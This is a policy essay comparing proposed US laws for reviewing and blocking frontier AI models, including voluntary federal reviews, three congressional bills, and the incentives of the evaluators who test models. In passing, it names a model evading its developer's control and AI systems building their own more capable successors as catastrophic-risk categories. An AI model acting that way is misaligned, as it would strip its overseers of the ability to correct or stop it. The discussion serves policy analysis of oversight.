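The US government's attitude changed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the model's cyberattack abilities as unprecedented and notes that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

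An executive order directs the government's own agencies. It can't prohibit a company from releasing a product unless an existing statute allows it. Because the review was voluntary, a developer could decline, or take part and then ignore the findings.

At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only a limited release, and officials cleared the model in July. The officials had no legal power to refuse clearance, but the same government buys AI services, controls exports of advanced chips and can investigate companies, so a developer may well treat its request as an order. A carmaker whose design fails receives a formal decision under published rules, whereas OpenAI would have had no formal refusal to challenge if officials had never cleared GPT-5.6.

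In August the White House drew up a framework for the reviews but did not publish it. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them, much as Volkswagen's engineers programmed their cars to recognise a published driving cycle. It is harder to justify secrecy about who decides, how long a review may take and what counts as a serious finding. Without that information, a developer can't tell whether officials are treating its competitors the same way. The framework was also voluntary, and officials still could not refuse a release.

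On 29 September President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a safety accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord carries no penalties, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. In October the White House announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

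The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

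These pledges are also voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An auditor hired on December 31 could report in 2028 without anyone breaking the agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". Even if an auditor found a model dangerous, the accord would not let the government stop its release.

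*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that compulsory approval would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If this is right, the United States already requires approval in practice, although no law does. Chinese regulators also turned a filing requirement into an approval requirement, but they can legally keep an unfiled service off the market.

### The three bills

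All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except for the last row.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
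| Stage | New bill, December 2026 | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Revised version, November 2026 |
| Approval needed before release? | Yes | No, but the government tests the model first and can block it | No, but the government can block it |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Federal safety standards | Regulator decides whether to approve | Binding | None binding |
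| Nearest vehicle system | Type-approval | Between the two, with binding standards and official tests before use | Self-certification and recall, without the standards |

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had made part of the case for it in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), which described truly independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions and called for a law to require them everywhere. MONITOR is the closest of the three to European type-approval. A developer would have to wait if the regulator had not decided by the planned launch date, and private organisations would do the testing, as technical services do for European authorities.

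The SAFE draft, by contrast, appears to let a developer release a model unless the Commerce Secretary stops it, provided the developer has met the government's standards and admitted its evaluators. American drug law once had a similar rule. In 1937 a medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people, after its manufacturer checked only the flavour, appearance and smell. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress then required evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to object. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency's positive approval. A rule that allows a product to be sold or released if officials miss a deadline is risky when the office is short of staff, as a new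 AI regulator probably would be.

In other respects SAFE goes further than any vehicle law. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, which addresses a difficulty listed in *Certified Safe*. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models, could make companies set and keep to limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. Car regulators have never limited how much new cars may improve, because cars don't design later cars. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

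*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the blocking power as a targeted measure for serious and immediate danger, alongside civil penalties. The Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. A developer that trains one or two frontier models a year would produce one to three more before the tests became compulsory.

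The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Bullock judged that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would have overridden state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* records that Obernolte introduced a shorter bill on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. That bill would still have displaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November Trahan replaced this override with a federal minimum that states may exceed, and extended the bill to cover catastrophic risks from AI systems that develop their own more capable successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

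Under the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, any company that had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body that would have access to unredacted records at any time.

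If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. If the Secretary issued a provisional order against Birch, the hypothetical model, on 4 March, it would expire on 18 April. A final order issued that day would expire on 17 July unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas a carmaker seeking type-approval has to show that its design complies. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day.

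This is close to the American system for cars, but without binding safety standards. FRONTIER's verifiers would instead judge whether the developer had done enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they simply compared expected benefits with expected losses, a popular model would pass far too easily, whereas a car has to pass the same crash test however well it sells. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the bill's threshold for a catastrophic incident. The expected loss is $100 million, so a model worth $1 billion to its users would pass with benefits ten times the expected loss.

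Two other drafts show what a narrower law might look like. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described Senate negotiations in September over a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, combined with an override of state laws. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

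Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The July version of FRONTIER carried a similar risk because it allowed any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order. Adding a narrow power helps only if it doesn't replace broader powers that officials could have used.

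### Who tests, and who pays them

European technical services, IVOs, CAISI and the outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could all examine the same product but have quite different reasons to be strict.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical service (European cars) | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, from services that an authority has designated | Results go to the approval authority |
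| IVO (July version of FRONTIER) | Developer, which retains it | Developer, from licensed bodies | Findings of imminent risk go to the Commerce Secretary |
| CAISI | Taxpayers | The government | CAISI, within its agreements with developers |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR has traditionally refused payment from developers | Anthropic | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Depends on the assessor | OpenAI | The assessors; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

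Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that reviewed its risk report, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope.

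METR's staff at Anthropic are comparable to bank examiners in their access, but they are there at the company's invitation, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. An embedded assessor can therefore lose its invitation by being too strict, while a technical service can lose its designation from the authority by being too lenient. A law such as Schiff's could correct this by making the assessor's presence compulsory, so that the company could not end it after a bad report.

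Bills and companies tend to focus on who pays evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer. Ownership matters too. In 2025 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors.

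Letting developers choose their IVO is probably the bigger problem. If a developer can pick any licensed IVO and replace it after a bad report, the IVOs will compete partly on leniency, as European approval authorities did for carmakers' fees. A regulator could prevent much of this by assigning each developer an IVO for a fixed term. It could also retest a sample of models using different testers, as the European Commission does with cars. The July version of FRONTIER relied on licensing and on an annual report by Congress's audit office on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

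Supporters of private verification see the competition as an advantage. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads a group called Fathom, argued that AI is hard to measure and moves too fast for fixed rules. He wanted a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. This could work if a verifier that missed a serious danger lost its licence or paid compensation. Without such penalties, competition would push verifiers to give customers what they usually want, which is a quick and favourable answer.

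The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, questions whether private assessors are necessary. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private industry that has to start from nothing. But the commentary warns that a compulsory review is effective only insofar as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Government testing on the SAFE model would therefore depend on Congress funding it every year. IVOs could sensibly do the long routine tests, while CAISI repeats the most important ones.

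Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his example. That body is private, but American brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. Without mandatory membership and government supervision, an AI body would be another voluntary accord.

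### Objections to approval, and the replies

Some of the best evidence against compulsory approval comes from people who want strict regulation. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent independent examiners inside AI companies, but says that AI has "no common measuring stick". There is no agreed way to tell when a model becomes dangerous, and no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk. The framework concludes that nothing else works without standards, because regulators have nothing to require and examiners have nothing to enforce. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A pass mark written today might therefore fail the *Chrysler* court's test of objectivity.

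To answer this objection, the framework would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check it against real incidents. *Certified Safe* would settle each model's requirements separately, during training. Both ideas are reasonable, but six months looks optimistic when the United Nations took about ten years to draft its rules for automated driving. The objection is strong against asking officials to certify that a model is safe in general, but weaker against letting them refuse a model that clearly fails on one of a few named hazards, because testers who disagree about borderline results can still agree about extreme ones.

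Of the objections to review, delay affects developers most directly. It also harms other people, although nobody can identify them, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them. Even a well-staffed office would have queues. Suppose CAISI has two teams and each needs four weeks per model. They could examine 26 models a year, far more than the ten or so that five leading developers might release. But if four developers applied on the same day, two of them would wait eight weeks instead of four. Developers would soon learn to apply early with unfinished models to keep a place in the queue, so testers would be examining models that nobody planned to release.

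Supporters can point to GPT-5.6, which some customers could use while the wider release was pending. A statute could make such limited releases routine, giving software defenders access first and adding users as results came in. It could also set a deadline for the regulator's decision. If the regulator missed it, a limited release could continue but not expand, which would avoid both automatic approval, as under the 1938 drug law, and an indefinite wait.

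Opponents have warned since 2023 that licences would protect the companies that already have them. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), accused some AI executives of wanting a cartel of government-approved suppliers, sheltered from start-ups and open-source competitors. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that if licences left the market to a few models, more products would share the same flaws. OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, according to Rubio-Licht, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. These actions are equally consistent with large developers expecting to benefit and with their being worried.

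The sponsors of the July version of FRONTIER replied that it covered only companies with substantial AI spending. Rep. Obernolte's office said this would let smaller innovators build new technologies instead of dealing with unnecessary red tape. The reply is persuasive on cost, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI development can afford a verifier. However, like New York's revenue test, the tiers would have left out a company that spent heavily but had almost no revenue.

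Established companies have complaints too. The technology trade association NetChoice objected that the compulsory audits in the June draft would put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July version let developers redact what they published but gave verifiers the full records, which is how car approval already works. Developers would still have to trust verifiers' staff not to take jobs with a competitor, and a waiting period before such moves would help.

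The objection about political discretion is harder to answer. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, who could delay a model from a company that had annoyed the White House or clear a dangerous one from a company that had pleased it. Vague standards make both easier. The programmer and researcher Jeremy Howard argued more broadly in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models to a few approved organisations would concentrate power in whoever controlled them. Car approval is less exposed to these dangers because tests such as those for seat belt strength have clear pass or fail results, and because few politicians care which car reaches the market first.

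Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and state what would end it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. These protections would make a politically motivated refusal visible and give the company a way to fight it, though they would not prevent one. The present process is voluntary, follows an unpublished framework and has none of these protections. Anyone who fears political interference therefore has more reason to object to the reviews of 2026 than to a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal.

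The last objection is that approval would bind only developers who apply for it. An unapproved car cannot get a number plate, but Americans can download an unapproved model from a country with no review. Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing infeasible largely because the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so more and more people could build one without permission. If American developers had to wait for approval and foreign ones did not, customers might also switch to models that no American official had examined.

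Supporters accept part of this. *Certified Safe* recommends research into tracking and detecting large training runs, and would require protection against theft to be in place before training begins. A law could also cover foreign developers that sell to Americans, and stop cloud companies from offering unapproved models to their customers. None of these measures would stop someone from running a downloaded copy on a private machine. But the newest and most capable models still tend to come from a few companies with enormous data centres, and others take time to match them. Requiring approval could stop an American developer from publishing dangerous weights in the meantime, giving software companies and hospitals some months to fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit. The benefit would depend on their using those months and on officials telling them what the tests had found.
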